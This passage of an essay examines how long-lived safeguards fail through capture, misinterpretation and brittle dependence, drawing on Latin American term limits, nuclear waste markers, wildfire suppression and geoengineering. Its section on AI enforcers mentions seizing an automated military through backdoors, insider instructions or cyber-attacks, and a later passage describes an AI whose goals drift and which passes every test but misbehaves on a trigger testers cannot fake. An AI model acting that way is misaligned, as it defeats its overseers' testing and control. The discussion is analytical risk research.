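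Bostrom raised a different objection in correspondence with Caplan, that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, because no country could keep a decisive new technology to itself long enough to subjugate the others. He worries that a democratic world government might later turn totalitarian, with no free country outside it.

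### Spreading control among several authorities

Daniel Deudney wants global control of nuclear weapons without a world state. In a 2016 interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, he argues that states have usually formed through conquest or in response to a shared outside enemy. Nuclear weapons make it easy for countries to destroy one another but hard to conquer one another, and the Earth has no outside enemy. He therefore expects any lasting order to consist of restraints that countries place on each other and that gain authority over time, while they cut their arsenals and make them slower to use.

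One measure in Daniel Deudney's *Bounding Power* is to give a global agency part of the launch codes for nuclear weapons, to release only under certain conditions. Capturing the agency would not let anyone order a launch, so it would be a much less valuable target than a world army. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* summarises the wider reasoning that a world government would have no foreign wars to fight, so people could deny it the kind of forces that national governments have used to kill their own citizens.

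Craig himself thinks this leaves the original danger in place. He argues that an authority without a monopoly on the weapons of war could not force a nuclear power to obey it, and his example is the failure of atomic control in 1946. American officials drew up a plan for a United Nations agency to take over atomic energy. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors, most of them Western, while the United States kept its bombs until the inspections were complete. Truman and his advisers feared that the Soviets would cheat, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was too weak. Neither side was willing to disarm on those terms.

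Craig concludes that only a world state could give a good enough guarantee. But Caplan fears a world state, and Craig admits that countries will not accept one that a single power dominates.

Dispersed restraints can also decay. Deudney's *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024) describes how the arms control achievements of the late Cold War have eroded since about 2000, with the United States withdrawing from several landmark treaties. He fairly blames the states for failing to persist, but a system of mutual restraint depends on states persisting. If dispersing control cut the capture risk in the earlier example from 1% to 0.1% per century but raised the residual risk from 0.1% to 2%, the total risk would rise from 1.6% to 2.6%.

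### Term limits that nobody could amend

Presidential term limits are a small-scale case of the same problem. They exist to stop presidents from keeping power for life. Several Latin American countries have entrenched them heavily, and presidents have attacked them often enough to show how well the entrenchment holds.

The Honduran constitution of 1982 had some of the strictest presidential term limits in the world. Article 239 allowed a president one four-year term in a lifetime, and Article 374 made this rule unamendable. Any official who proposed changing it would lose office at once and be barred from it for ten years. The penal code also threatened anyone who promoted re-election with five to ten years in prison, according to *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution?* (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, 2019).

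Manuel Zelaya became president in 2006 and soon began to talk about an assembly to write a new constitution. Landau (2015) recounts in *Honduras* that Zelaya's opponents said he wanted to abolish the term limit, though he never admitted it. Courts ruled that his plan for a non-binding public vote on the assembly was illegal. He went ahead anyway, and his supporters broke into a military base to get the ballots. Early on 28 June 2009, senior officers came to his home and forced him onto a plane to Costa Rica. Later that day, Congress declared that he had lost office by violating Article 239 and replaced him with Roberto Micheletti, the president of Congress.

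Congress had no power under the constitution to remove a president. Landau and the other scholars who analysed the crisis for the country's truth commission found that Zelaya had broken the law by pressing on with the vote, and that Congress and the army had broken the constitution by removing him. Some other lawyers defend the removal. The Organization of American States suspended Honduras for two years, the country lost substantial foreign aid, and Zelaya never returned to office.

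In late 2012 Congress replaced four of the five judges on the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber, again without any power to do so, after the four had voted to strike down a law on the removal of police officers. On 22 April 2015 the new chamber threw out the term limit. The complaint came from a former president and fifteen legislators from the ruling National Party. One judge reportedly tried to change his vote the next day, which would have sent the case to the full Supreme Court, but his colleagues didn't let him. Honduras now had no presidential term limit, and by March 2017 the sitting president, Juan Orlando Hernández, was seeking re-election.

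The judges' reasoning was weak. Landau and Sheppard (2015), in *The Honduran Constitutional Chamber's Decision Erasing Presidential Term Limits*, explain that the judges relied mostly on free speech, which the ban on proposing changes to the term limit did restrict. But the judges used this to strike down all of Article 239, including the limit itself, and then held that Article 374 had nothing left to protect. They also borrowed from a doctrine that lets courts strike down constitutional amendments that contradict a constitution's basic principles, although the term limit was part of the original constitution. Landau and Sheppard note that the same political forces had used the rule against Zelaya six years earlier.

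So the entrenchment bound only one side. Zelaya's opponents used it to justify removing him, but it did not stop them once they could choose the judges. Even when a text forbids amendment, somebody still has to decide what it means and whether it applies. Closing the ordinary route to change gives others more reason to try to control those few people.

In October 2009, a Nicaraguan court controlled by President Daniel Ortega also used the doctrine of unconstitutional amendments to strike down the limits that kept him from staying in office.

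*From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) lists six provisions against re-election in El Salvador's 1983 constitution. Article 152 barred anyone who had been president in the immediately preceding term, Article 88 made violating the rule on alternation in the presidency grounds for insurrection, and Article 248 put the rules on alternation beyond amendment. On 1 May 2021 the Legislative Assembly dismissed every judge of the Constitutional Chamber and appointed new ones the same day, ignoring the selection procedure. Four months later the new judges ruled that the ban applied to the previous president, not the sitting one, Nayib Bukele. He won re-election and began a second term in June 2024.

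On 31 July 2025 the Assembly removed the remaining limits on re-election by 57 votes to 3, in under four hours. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and abolished run-off elections. According to International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025), a transitional clause cuts Bukele's current term short so that the new rules can take effect in 2027. Article 248 still prohibited any change to the rules on re-election when the Assembly voted, but there was no independent court left to enforce it.

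Entrenched rules do sometimes outlast the people who get round them. El Salvador's 1886 constitution had an unamendable ban on consecutive terms, and in 1939 the dictator Maximiliano Hernández Martínez brought in a new constitution with an exception for himself. After his regime collapsed in 1944, the country reinstated the 1886 constitution. Courts can also enforce these limits, as in 2010, when Colombia's constitutional judges stopped a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe run for a third consecutive term. But across seven Latin American countries where presidents tried to weaken term limits, *Presidential Term Limits in Latin America* (2018) found that courts did not obstruct most attempts.

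These cases do not give a failure rate, because they include only presidents who tried to get past the rule and omit any who stepped down because it looked too hard to break. The Honduran limit lasted 33 years, which is long by the standards of national constitutions but very short for a safeguard meant to be permanent.

### Leaving a few ways to change the rules

Landau and Sheppard suggest protecting sensitive rules with large majorities and restrictions on timing, while leaving some lawful way to change them. The Honduran truth commission had found that the unamendable clause might have contributed to the crisis of 2009, because it left no formal way to settle the dispute. A comparable global safeguard would be an institution that people could change only through a few approved procedures, each slow and public.

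Such procedures are open to capture too. Amending El Salvador's constitution used to take the votes of two successive legislatures, so that voters could intervene between them. In April 2024 the outgoing legislature voted to let a single legislature make amendments, and in January 2025 the newly elected one ratified the change. The safeguard worked as intended, but it only delayed the change by nine months because voters had elected another legislature that wanted it. Ecuador's constitution had easier and harder procedures for different kinds of change, and the Constitutional Court let President Rafael Correa use the easiest one to remove all term limits.

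An approved procedure protects a safeguard only if different people control different stages of the procedure and someone independent decides which procedure applies. Even without these conditions, delay helps by giving opponents time to organise, provided they are free to do so.

### Safeguards with a bias from the start

Sometimes the people who write a safeguard build their own ends into it, so nobody needs to capture it later. Suteu (2018), in *Unamendability and Exclusion*, argues that majorities have used eternity clauses, constitutional clauses that nobody may amend, to make their own values permanent, as well as to protect democracy and rights, the purpose legal scholars usually cite in defending them. Her main example is Romania.

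Romania's constitution describes the country as a "national" state, and its eternity clause protects both that description and the official language. Silvia Suteu's *The Multinational State That Wasn't* (2017) traces this to the nationalism of late communist and early post-communist Romania and to fear of the Hungarian minority. The assembly that wrote the constitution in 1990 and 1991 disregarded calls for a more pluralist definition and clearer protection of minorities. Representatives of the Hungarian community still contest the description, and people invoke it whenever anyone proposes reorganising the country's regions.

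The Romanian clause, part of an otherwise liberal constitution, does what its drafters wanted, and no later tyrant took it over. Careful rules about who may guard or interpret it would only serve their purpose better. The effect on the people it excludes is much the same as if it had been captured, though someone could object that this isn't capture because the clause's purpose never changed.

A global safeguard could easily have a similar bias. The final American version of the 1946 plan for atomic control, presented by Bernard Baruch, barred Security Council members from vetoing the punishment of a suspected violator. American officials already knew that the Soviet Union had an atomic project. Whatever its merits as protection against nuclear war, the plan would have given the United States a long head start.

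Suteu also describes governments that first take over a state and then entrench. EUCANet's *Friends or Foes?* reports her view that populists in power have been as comfortable with unamendable rules as their opponents have. Such governments may have an easier time where permanent rules are normal and respectable.

### What changes when the enforcers are AI systems

Everyone who has captured a safeguard so far has needed other people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could lose influence as AI replaces them, describes two ways in which this need restrains governments. A government cannot antagonise its police and army too much, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers and officials can also refuse particular orders. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought's *Policy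 ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* credits them with probably preventing something much worse.

AI systems could remove both restraints. A dictator could build a totally loyal army and police force of drones and robots, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes, and use them to suppress any uprising. AI surveillance might also let a government predict protests and shut them down before they put any pressure on it. Forethought adds that AI could also remove the delays that large bureaucracies have always caused governments. Outsiders would find it hard to step in, because much of the work is secret, legislatures often lack access to it, and AI suppliers' contracts often prevent them from keeping any data.

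Control of such a force could also change hands very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists political subversion, backdoors, hidden instructions from insiders and cyber-attacks as ways to take over an automated military. A cyber-attack is especially attractive because it disables an enemy's forces and gives them to the attacker. The movement that captured the inspectorate in the earlier example had to win over its staff, perhaps taking decades, but if AI systems did the inspecting, one person with the right access might be able to capture it in an afternoon.

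AI also weakens both checks in Caplan's account. He thought better surveillance would do little for totalitarian regimes, because their real problem was secret sceptics rising through the party. The ageless AI officials that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would largely solve that problem. A regime that shut out the world might also no longer stagnate if AI did its research. If so, a totalitarian state might last a very long time even with free countries next door.

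Caplan's confidence that world government would begin democratically looks weaker as well. He assumed that nobody could stay far enough ahead for long enough to dominate everyone else. But if growth speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger and larger lead in power, even when every country is on the same path. An economy one year ahead of its rival is about 7% larger if economies double every ten years, twice as large if they double every year, and sixteen times as large if they double every three months.

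Commanders in Seoul refused to help, but soldiers do not always side with the constitution, and officers in Tegucigalpa forced an elected president onto a plane. An AI force that reliably refused unlawful orders might be a better check than a human one, and Forethought is concerned about AI systems that are unconstrained or loyal to a particular person. The British principle that humans must always retain control over AI would not by itself rule out such loyalty, since a robot army that obeys a dictator is under human control.

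The AI's designers would also have to decide whose rulings on lawfulness it should accept. If they chose a country's constitutional court, an AI in El Salvador after May 2021 would have accepted rulings from judges whom the Legislative Assembly had appointed in a day.

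## Misinterpretation: how a fixed rule changes its meaning

The Honduran and Salvadoran judges reinterpreted their constitutions to benefit people in power. Misinterpretation, by contrast, means applying a safeguard in good faith in a way that no longer serves its purpose. It can happen even if nobody has changed the text.

### Four ways an unchanged text can fail

**Words change meaning.** Thomas Sebeok, an American scholar of signs and symbols, notes in *Pandora's Box* (1982) that modern readers understand Middle English unreliably and Old English not at all. Middle English is probably more dangerous, because readers who half understand a text may act on the wrong meaning without knowing they need a translator. Gestures have the same problem. A circle made with thumb and forefinger means "OK" to Americans, "money" in Japan and "worthless" in the south of France.

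A fixed rule can change its meaning when new cases arise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that nobody can now work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies create, because those writers recorded too little of their views. Later readers have to extend the text themselves, and honest readers do so in different ways.

**People forget the purpose.** Anyone can recognise the people and animals in ancient cave drawings, but nobody knows what the artists were trying to communicate. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) reports one expert team's similar worry that a frightening monument at a nuclear waste site might end up as a religious site.

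**The rule was wrong to begin with.** In this case, people apply the rule exactly as intended. For example, the US government has reserved 16 square miles around a nuclear waste site in New Mexico, but the design puts the waste under less than a fifth of a square mile. If signs banned drilling across the whole area, people who obeyed would avoid a lot of harmless ground for thousands of years. People who drilled near the edge and found nothing might stop believing the other warnings.

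These failures need different remedies. Translators can deal with changes in language, and a judge who understands what the drafters wanted can deal with new cases. A record of the reasons for a rule helps people remember its purpose. But if the rule was a mistake, somebody has to be able to change it.

### Warning people about buried nuclear waste

A warning sign is one of the simplest safeguards. Nobody has to enforce it, and the people who read it have their own good reasons to obey. American attempts to design one for nuclear waste show how hard it is to keep even a simple message understandable.

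Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for many thousands of years. If it is buried deep enough, the main risk is that somebody will drill into it without knowing it is there. The US rules for such sites cover 10,000 years, and planners cannot assume that guards and fences will work for more than the first hundred. After that they have to rely on markers, archives and other measures that need no staff.

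In 1980 the Department of Energy set up a task force on the problem, and the engineering company Bechtel hired Sebeok as a consultant to it. His formal report came out in 1984. Bechtel commissioned it for the Office of Nuclear Waste Isolation, according to Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025). *Pandora's Box* is an earlier version of the report's argument.

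Sebeok thought that no message could be sure to last 10,000 years, so he proposed that each message be written for only about three generations. It would ask readers to rewrite it after about 250 years, in whatever form worked best by then, and to include the same request in the new version. The message would need about forty rewrites to last 10,000 years. If each had a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about two thirds, and at 95% it would be about 13%. These figures are a little pessimistic, since a generation that failed to rewrite the message might still be able to read the old one.

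To keep the relay going, Sebeok proposed an "atomic priesthood", a commission of physicists, experts on radiation sickness, linguists, anthropologists and others that would choose its own members and be independent of governments. Only the commission would know the truth. Everybody else would learn a legend, retold in a yearly ritual, so that they would avoid the site out of superstition. Sebeok called this a "false trail". The commission might also hint that people who ignored the warnings would suffer supernatural punishment.

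Sebeok admitted that nothing could guarantee that later generations would do as they were told. The folklore specialists he consulted knew of no precedent except the curses on the tombs of some pharaohs, which did not stop grave robbers.

The priesthood would cope well with changes in language, because its members would keep translating the message. But it would deliberately make almost everyone forget the rule's purpose. If the waste became harmless, or people found a safe way to remove it, only the priesthood would know that the taboo was pointless. A secretive body that chooses its own members and controls what everyone else believes would also be an attractive target for capture.

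### The Sandia marker study

A decade later, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, asked thirteen experts to design markers for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. The plant is a repository in New Mexico for waste from the nuclear weapons programme, about 650 metres underground in a bed of salt. The experts worked in two teams and included linguists, anthropologists, astronomers and materials scientists.

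Both teams decided that the warnings had to be truthful, partly because people who found one part false might not believe the rest. Both wanted large earth banks, stone markers in several languages, small buried markers and rooms with detailed information. They also wanted cheap materials, so that nobody would be tempted to take the markers for reuse.

Team A wanted the place itself to feel threatening, with jagged banks radiating from an empty centre. Stone walls would carry a short warning, including the words "Do not dig or drill here before A.D. 12,000", in the six languages of the United Nations and in Navajo. A human face would appear on each side of the warning, one showing horror and the other sickness. The team distrusted other pictures because it thought their meaning was too easily lost. Sebeok had made a similar point with a drawing of a crowd that might be either fighting or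 dancing.

Team B relied much more on pictures and wanted the site to be plain and informative. It didn't try to convey a message through the feeling of the place.

Team A's design assumes that certain landscapes frighten people of every culture. This may be true, but the team had little evidence for it. Its members noted that they were all white and highly educated and that only one of them was a woman, and they wanted tests in many cultures before anybody built the markers. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, a study by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues of possible future societies around the site, gives a reason to doubt the assumption. American readers sometimes find a twentieth-century novel alien even though its author shares their Western tradition, and a reader in the year 12,000 would have much less in common with the author.

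Each team then estimated the chance that its markers would still exist at various dates and, if they did, the chance that people about to dig would understand them. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the markers survive and are understood. The table shows the result using Team B's estimates for people looking for minerals.

| Technology compared with today's | After 500 years | After 2,000 years | After 10,000 years |
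|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced | 81% | 77% | 84% |
| Similar | 81% | 68% | 48% |
| Less advanced | 72% | 49% | 12% |

The members of Team A separately estimated the chance that the warning gets through after 10,000 years. For a society with technology like today's, their estimates ranged from 12% to 53%. For a less advanced society, four of the six estimates were 3% or lower. Although a less advanced society would be less able to understand the markers, most of the team thought the markers were more likely to survive there, since an advanced society might remove them.

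These estimates are the teams' judgements of their own designs, and nobody can check them. Sandia had also asked whether people who understood the warning would obey it, but both teams left this out. Team A reasoned that the rules cover only accidental intrusion, so its job was done once people understood the warning.

Drilling is likely to be most common in the first few centuries, while there is still oil and gas to find, which is also when the markers are most likely to work. The regulations allow planners to count the markers as reducing the risk, and *Effectiveness of Passive Institutional Controls in Reducing Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Guzowski and colleagues, 1996) describes a task force set up to estimate by how much. According to EPA's *Passive Institutional Controls*, some members of an advisory committee thought any such reduction should be counted for only a small fraction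 of the 10,000 years.

### Whether a warning attracts people

Before the marker teams met, a separate panel considered who might live near the site and why they might dig there (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991, *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*). Two of the panel's four teams recommended leaving the site unmarked, because markers would attract curious visitors.

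Both marker teams disagreed. Team B argued that the existing mining and oil production nearby made accidental drilling a real possibility. Team A thought it would be wrong to leave people ignorant of a danger buried beneath them. It added that future scientists could easily detect that much buried metal and radioactive material anyway.

But Team A also thought that the markers had to be on the scale of the pyramids. Thousands of inscriptions from our time will survive, and nobody will bother to translate the one on the markers unless it looks important. A monument that looks important is also likely to attract treasure hunters.

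Whether markers do more harm than good depends on how many extra diggers they attract. Team B's figures for markers that survive 10,000 years are that societies with technology like today's would understand the warning 80% of the time, and less advanced societies 30% of the time. If everyone who understands the warning stops, markers would increase the number who go ahead only if they attracted more than five times as many would-be diggers in the first case, or about 43% more in the second. But a less advanced society would find it much harder to dig through 650 metres of rock and salt, so its misunderstandings would be less dangerous. On these numbers, the case for marking the site looks good, though not overwhelming.

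### How AGI could keep a rule's meaning fixed

The marker designers could not be there to answer their readers' questions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think institutions run by AGI could avoid this problem, and they describe several ways to do so.

Digital error correction keeps stored information intact. Suppose a computer stores three copies of each digit, and each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong at the next check. If the computer then resets all three to the majority value, the digit goes wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, it happens about 0.001% of the time. Real codes use storage more efficiently. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by running each step several times and using the most common answer. Keeping copies in many places protects the information against local disasters.

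**Preserved minds** could decide cases that the founders had not foreseen. An institution could store a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had discussed awkward cases with the founders at length. The institution could then start up the stored mind when such a case arose.

**Resetting** deals with changes in the AI systems themselves. A system that works in the world has to learn, and learning might gradually change its goals. The institution could repeatedly return its systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. If a job needed long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the system doing it and block anything catastrophic.

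The institution could reduce the effect of chance by starting many copies of the original mind, giving them the facts in different orders and following the majority vote. If the answer depended on the order, that would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are not equally confident about all of this.

| Claim | How confident they are |
|---|---|
| An institution could store its goals without losing information | The argument seems solid |
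| People could build AI systems that share those goals | Somewhat less certain, but likely with enough time and investment |
| The institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to | More likely than not |
| A dominant institution could survive disasters and rivals | Solid, except against alien civilisations |
| A civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years | Especially confident |
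| A society could stay stable for a trillion years | More likely than not, if it meets no aliens |

They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are confident about millions of years partly because a civilisation could last that long on Earth without making any progress.

### Where these methods fall short

Error correction can preserve the text of a rule, but it can't settle how the rule applies. The British principle that humans must always retain control over AI could be stored for a billion years without losing a letter, and people would still have to decide what counts as control. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise argue that error correction ensures an AI program runs correctly, but that the program can still learn something that changes its goals.

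Preserved minds are a much better answer, but they have to be told how the world has changed. Suppose a stored judge wakes after 3,000 years to decide whether some new organism breaks a ban on engineering deadly viruses. If it studies 3,000 years of biology, it may change in the process. If it relies on a summary, whoever writes the summary has a lot of influence over the decision. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest giving different summaries to different copies and letting the copies discuss which summaries are fair. They think this would remove much, though perhaps not all, of the arbitrariness.

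Voting works only if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose each copy has an independent 10% chance of getting a case wrong. A majority of five copies is wrong about 0.9% of the time, and a majority of 101 almost never. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the case exploits a blind spot in the original mind, so that every copy makes the same mistake. The error rate is then at least 2% however many copies vote. Copies of one mind are especially likely to share blind spots because they learned the same things, and showing them the arguments in a different order does not change that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend using voting only to counter drift that is effectively random.

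It is also hard to tell drift from learning. Suppose the founders banned all work on dangerous viruses, and people later discovered a vaccine that could be made only by engineering such a virus. A judge who knew about the vaccine might allow the work, and a freshly reset judge might then conclude that the first had been corrupted. The test would detect a real difference without showing which judge was right.

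Testing could also miss an AI system whose goals had drifted. The system might behave well in every test and misbehave only when it saw something the testers could not fake, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising the system closely whenever something like this appears, and using tools to inspect its internal reasoning. They acknowledge that resetting and testing minds in these ways could be seriously wrong if the minds matter morally.

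The strictest methods prevent hard cases from arising. An institution could stop its AI systems from hearing any argument that tended to change their minds, and stop everyone else from exploring it too. That would end progress in at least some parts of philosophy. The institution could also halt technological development, so that no situation arose that its founders had not considered.

Halting technology to avoid misinterpretation of a safeguard against extinction would have very serious drawbacks. It would stop the research that might produce a defence against the danger and make the safeguard unnecessary. A civilisation that stopped developing technology might also be unable to leave the Earth before it became uninhabitable.

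### Whether a preserved mistake is better than drift

These methods preserve a mistake just as well as a good rule, so it matters how likely the founders were to be wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that the founders chose a bad rule. If an institution preserves the rule perfectly, there is an 80% chance that it is good forever and a 20% chance that it is bad forever. Now suppose that people can change the rule, and that each century a good rule has a 1% chance of turning into a bad one and people have a 5% chance of correcting a bad one. In the long run, the rule is good about 83% of the time. By this measure, a changeable rule is slightly better than a perfectly preserved one.

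The comparison changes if a bad rule can lead to extinction. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six per century while the rule is bad and zero while it is good. After a hundred centuries, 80% of the worlds that preserved the rule would survive, but only about 39% of the worlds with a changeable rule would, because most of those would have had a bad rule at some point. So if a rule is the only thing preventing extinction, and the founders probably got it right, the case for preserving it exactly is strong.

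Some mistaken rules make people's lives worse without killing everyone, such as a ban on viruses that also stops people making vaccines. People could eventually correct such a rule if it were changeable, but a perfectly preserved one might last as long as civilisation. Preserving a narrow rule against a specific disaster is therefore much safer than preserving a broad set of values, though even a narrow rule can contain a mistake.

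Landau and Sheppard would leave some lawful way to change a constitution. Similarly, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Error correction would be useful here even if nobody used it to enforce anything, because people could use it to preserve the original rule and the founders' reasons perfectly, and later generations could consult them before deciding what to change.

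Team A's design does something similar on a small scale. Each message wall has a blank space where later people can add the warning in their own language, while the original versions stay beside it. Somebody might add a bad translation, but anyone who doubted it could compare it with the others.

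## Brittle failure: how preventing small failures can lead to a large one

Even if nobody captures or misreads a safeguard, it can cause harm by working so well for so long that people come to depend on it. Its failure is brittle if it happens suddenly and leaves them worse off than if the safeguard had never existed.

Suppose a river floods a town every ten years and ruins the 20 houses on low ground each time. The town builds an embankment that holds back every flood except the worst one in a century. Without the small floods, the low ground looks safe, and after fifty years there are 2,000 houses on it. Nobody keeps a boat any more or remembers which streets flood first. The council buys a second pump in case the first one breaks, and installs it in the same basement. When the river finally comes over the embankment, it floods 2,000 houses instead of 20 and disables both pumps.

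Without the embankment, the town would have lost 200 houses in a century, 20 at a time. The embankment made floods ten times rarer, but people then built behind it, so the flood that did come was a hundred times worse and destroyed 2,000 houses in a night. If people had kept building elsewhere, that flood would have destroyed only 20. A safeguard like this does more harm than good when it makes failures more damaging by a larger factor than it makes them rarer.

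Making an embankment permanent gives people longer to build behind it and to forget that the river can flood. If nobody may alter it, pressure for change can also grow until people remove it entirely, as they sometimes replace a constitution they cannot amend.

### Fighting every forest fire

Firefighters can easily put out a small, cool fire but can do little about a large, hot one in extreme weather, so attacking every fire removes the mild ones and leaves the worst. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this the "suppression bias" in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. It differs from the better-known "suppression paradox", in which vegetation that didn't burn this year fuels a fiercer fire later.

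Almost every landscape has some firefighting, so there are few without it to use for comparison. Kreider and colleagues therefore simulated thousands of fires with identical weather, fuel and ignitions, and changed only the firefighting. One scenario had none. Three others (moderate, high and maximum) suppressed mild fires more than intense ones, as most real firefighting does. The fifth, which they call "progressive", focused on the more intense fires that firefighters could still control and let more of the mild ones burn. They ran the scenarios over conditions representing 240 years of a drying climate and, separately, 240 years of accumulating fuel.

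| Time for the yearly burned area to double | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the climate dries | 39 years | 14 years | 44 years |
| As fuel accumulates | 94 years | 19 years | 133 years |

Under maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires. The average fire was also more severe, and the increase was equal to what 102 years of drying would have caused.

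These figures sound worse than they are. If firefighters stop 99 fires out of 100 while they are small, the one that escapes will account for nearly all the burned area, even if it grows no bigger than it would have without them. Maximum suppression still reduced the total area burned, and burned area grows so quickly under it partly because it starts from a low level. The suppression bias alone is therefore not enough for a brittle failure, since nobody in the model loses more land than they would have without firefighters. The extra fuel could leave people worse off, but Kreider and colleagues deliberately excluded that effect from their comparison.

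Firefighting is more effective in other models. In *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89% and also reduced the share burned by large fires. The benefit of suppression depends heavily on whether firefighters can stop large fires too.

The bias may also have a political effect that is harder to model. Kreider and colleagues point out that people who see only disastrous fires are less likely to support letting mild ones burn, so the policy tends to sustain itself. Their progressive scenario did better than maximum suppression because it let small failures continue.

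### Stopping solar geoengineering suddenly

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. In the version researchers discuss most, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles fall out within a few years, so the aircraft would have to keep spraying. The spraying wouldn't remove greenhouse gases, so if it stopped, temperatures would rise quickly towards where they would have been without it. This rapid warming is known as termination shock.

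Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, describe how this could happen even though everyone would want to avoid it. A pandemic or a nuclear war destroys the world's ability to keep spraying. Temperatures then rise by about 2 °C per decade, roughly ten times the rate of warming when they wrote. Survivors might otherwise have lived by farming with hand tools, but the climate changes so fast that they don't know what to plant, may not have the right seeds, and have no climate scientists left to ask. Baum and colleagues cannot rule out human extinction, though they say almost nobody has studied how a collapsed society would cope.

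A better programme would leave survivors worse off if it failed. A rogue country's programme would be easy to interrupt, but would probably stop before it had masked much warming. A programme with broad international support would survive almost any disruption, masking more warming each decade while emissions continued. Only a far bigger disaster could stop it, and the rebound would be far larger.

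Baum and colleagues would compare the chance of permanent ruin with and without the technology, rather than rule out its use. They admit that a world spared from gradual warming might be stronger when the first disaster came.

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that people could avoid the shock fairly easily. It would happen only if the cooling were more than a few tenths of a degree, stopped suddenly and stayed off for many months. Even a large programme could be phased out gradually, at about 50 years for each degree of cooling, which would keep the extra warming to 0.2 °C per decade. After a sudden stop, the particles would clear slowly, with 92% still in the stratosphere a month after the last flight and half remaining for over eight months. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) cites a simulation in which a one-year interruption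 reduced the cooling by about 20%, and the cooling then recovered without any rapid warming.

That leaves time to send up spare aircraft. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme would cost $50 billion to set up and $12.5 billion a year to run. The world economy would have to shrink by over 90% before restarting the programme cost the 20 largest economies more than 1% of their remaining output. By comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%. Parker and Irvine therefore think that, as long as several countries keep spare equipment, only a global catastrophe without precedent in modern history could force a termination shock.

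The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that this assumes a great deal of good behaviour. States can afford to cut emissions too, and mostly haven't cut them enough. If the drones come from one country and the nozzles from another, spreading the system across the world doesn't protect it from an earthquake or an attack in either country. Whoever owns a complete backup would control the world's temperature if the main system broke, so they would have a reason to break it. McKinnon thinks countries might race to build backups and sabotage each other's, which could make a termination shock more likely.

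The sabotage story is speculative, and any country tempted to try it would also suffer if its own backup didn't work. Parker and Irvine seem right that spare equipment would deal with an earthquake or a regional war, but they accept that it would not help in the kind of collapse Baum and colleagues describe. Backups would therefore make the shock much rarer but no smaller. Backups would also make the programme harder to end. If many countries can spray, no single country can stop the spraying, and Parker and Irvine recognise that poor countries harmed by it might be unable to do anything about it.

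### Why backups help less than they seem to

Two barriers that each fail 1% of the time will fail together once in 10,000 trials if their failures are independent, but usually they aren't. Jones (2025) says in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, that common causes, which disable several components at once, typically account for about a tenth of all failures.

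In that case, each barrier's 1% splits into 0.1% from causes that disable both barriers and 0.9% from causes that affect it alone. The chance that both fail from separate causes is 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.0081%. Adding the 0.1% gives 0.1081%, about once in 900 trials. The second barrier still helps, but both fail about eleven times as often as in the simple calculation.

| Number of barriers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
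|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

The third barrier adds very little and the fourth almost nothing, because more identical barriers cannot reduce the risk below the risk from their common cause.

Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, collects cases in which a system and its backups failed together. In 1982 a Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, though it could have flown on one. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 exploded, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems that the pilots needed to steer. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket failed on a number too large for it and handed control to its backup, which had the same software and shut down for the same reason. The rocket broke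 up soon afterwards.

The 747's engines restarted once it left the ash, and it landed safely. Before that flight, the industry had calculated that losing all four engines was almost impossible, so it had not prepared for such a failure and had taught pilots to treat any sign of one as a faulty instrument.

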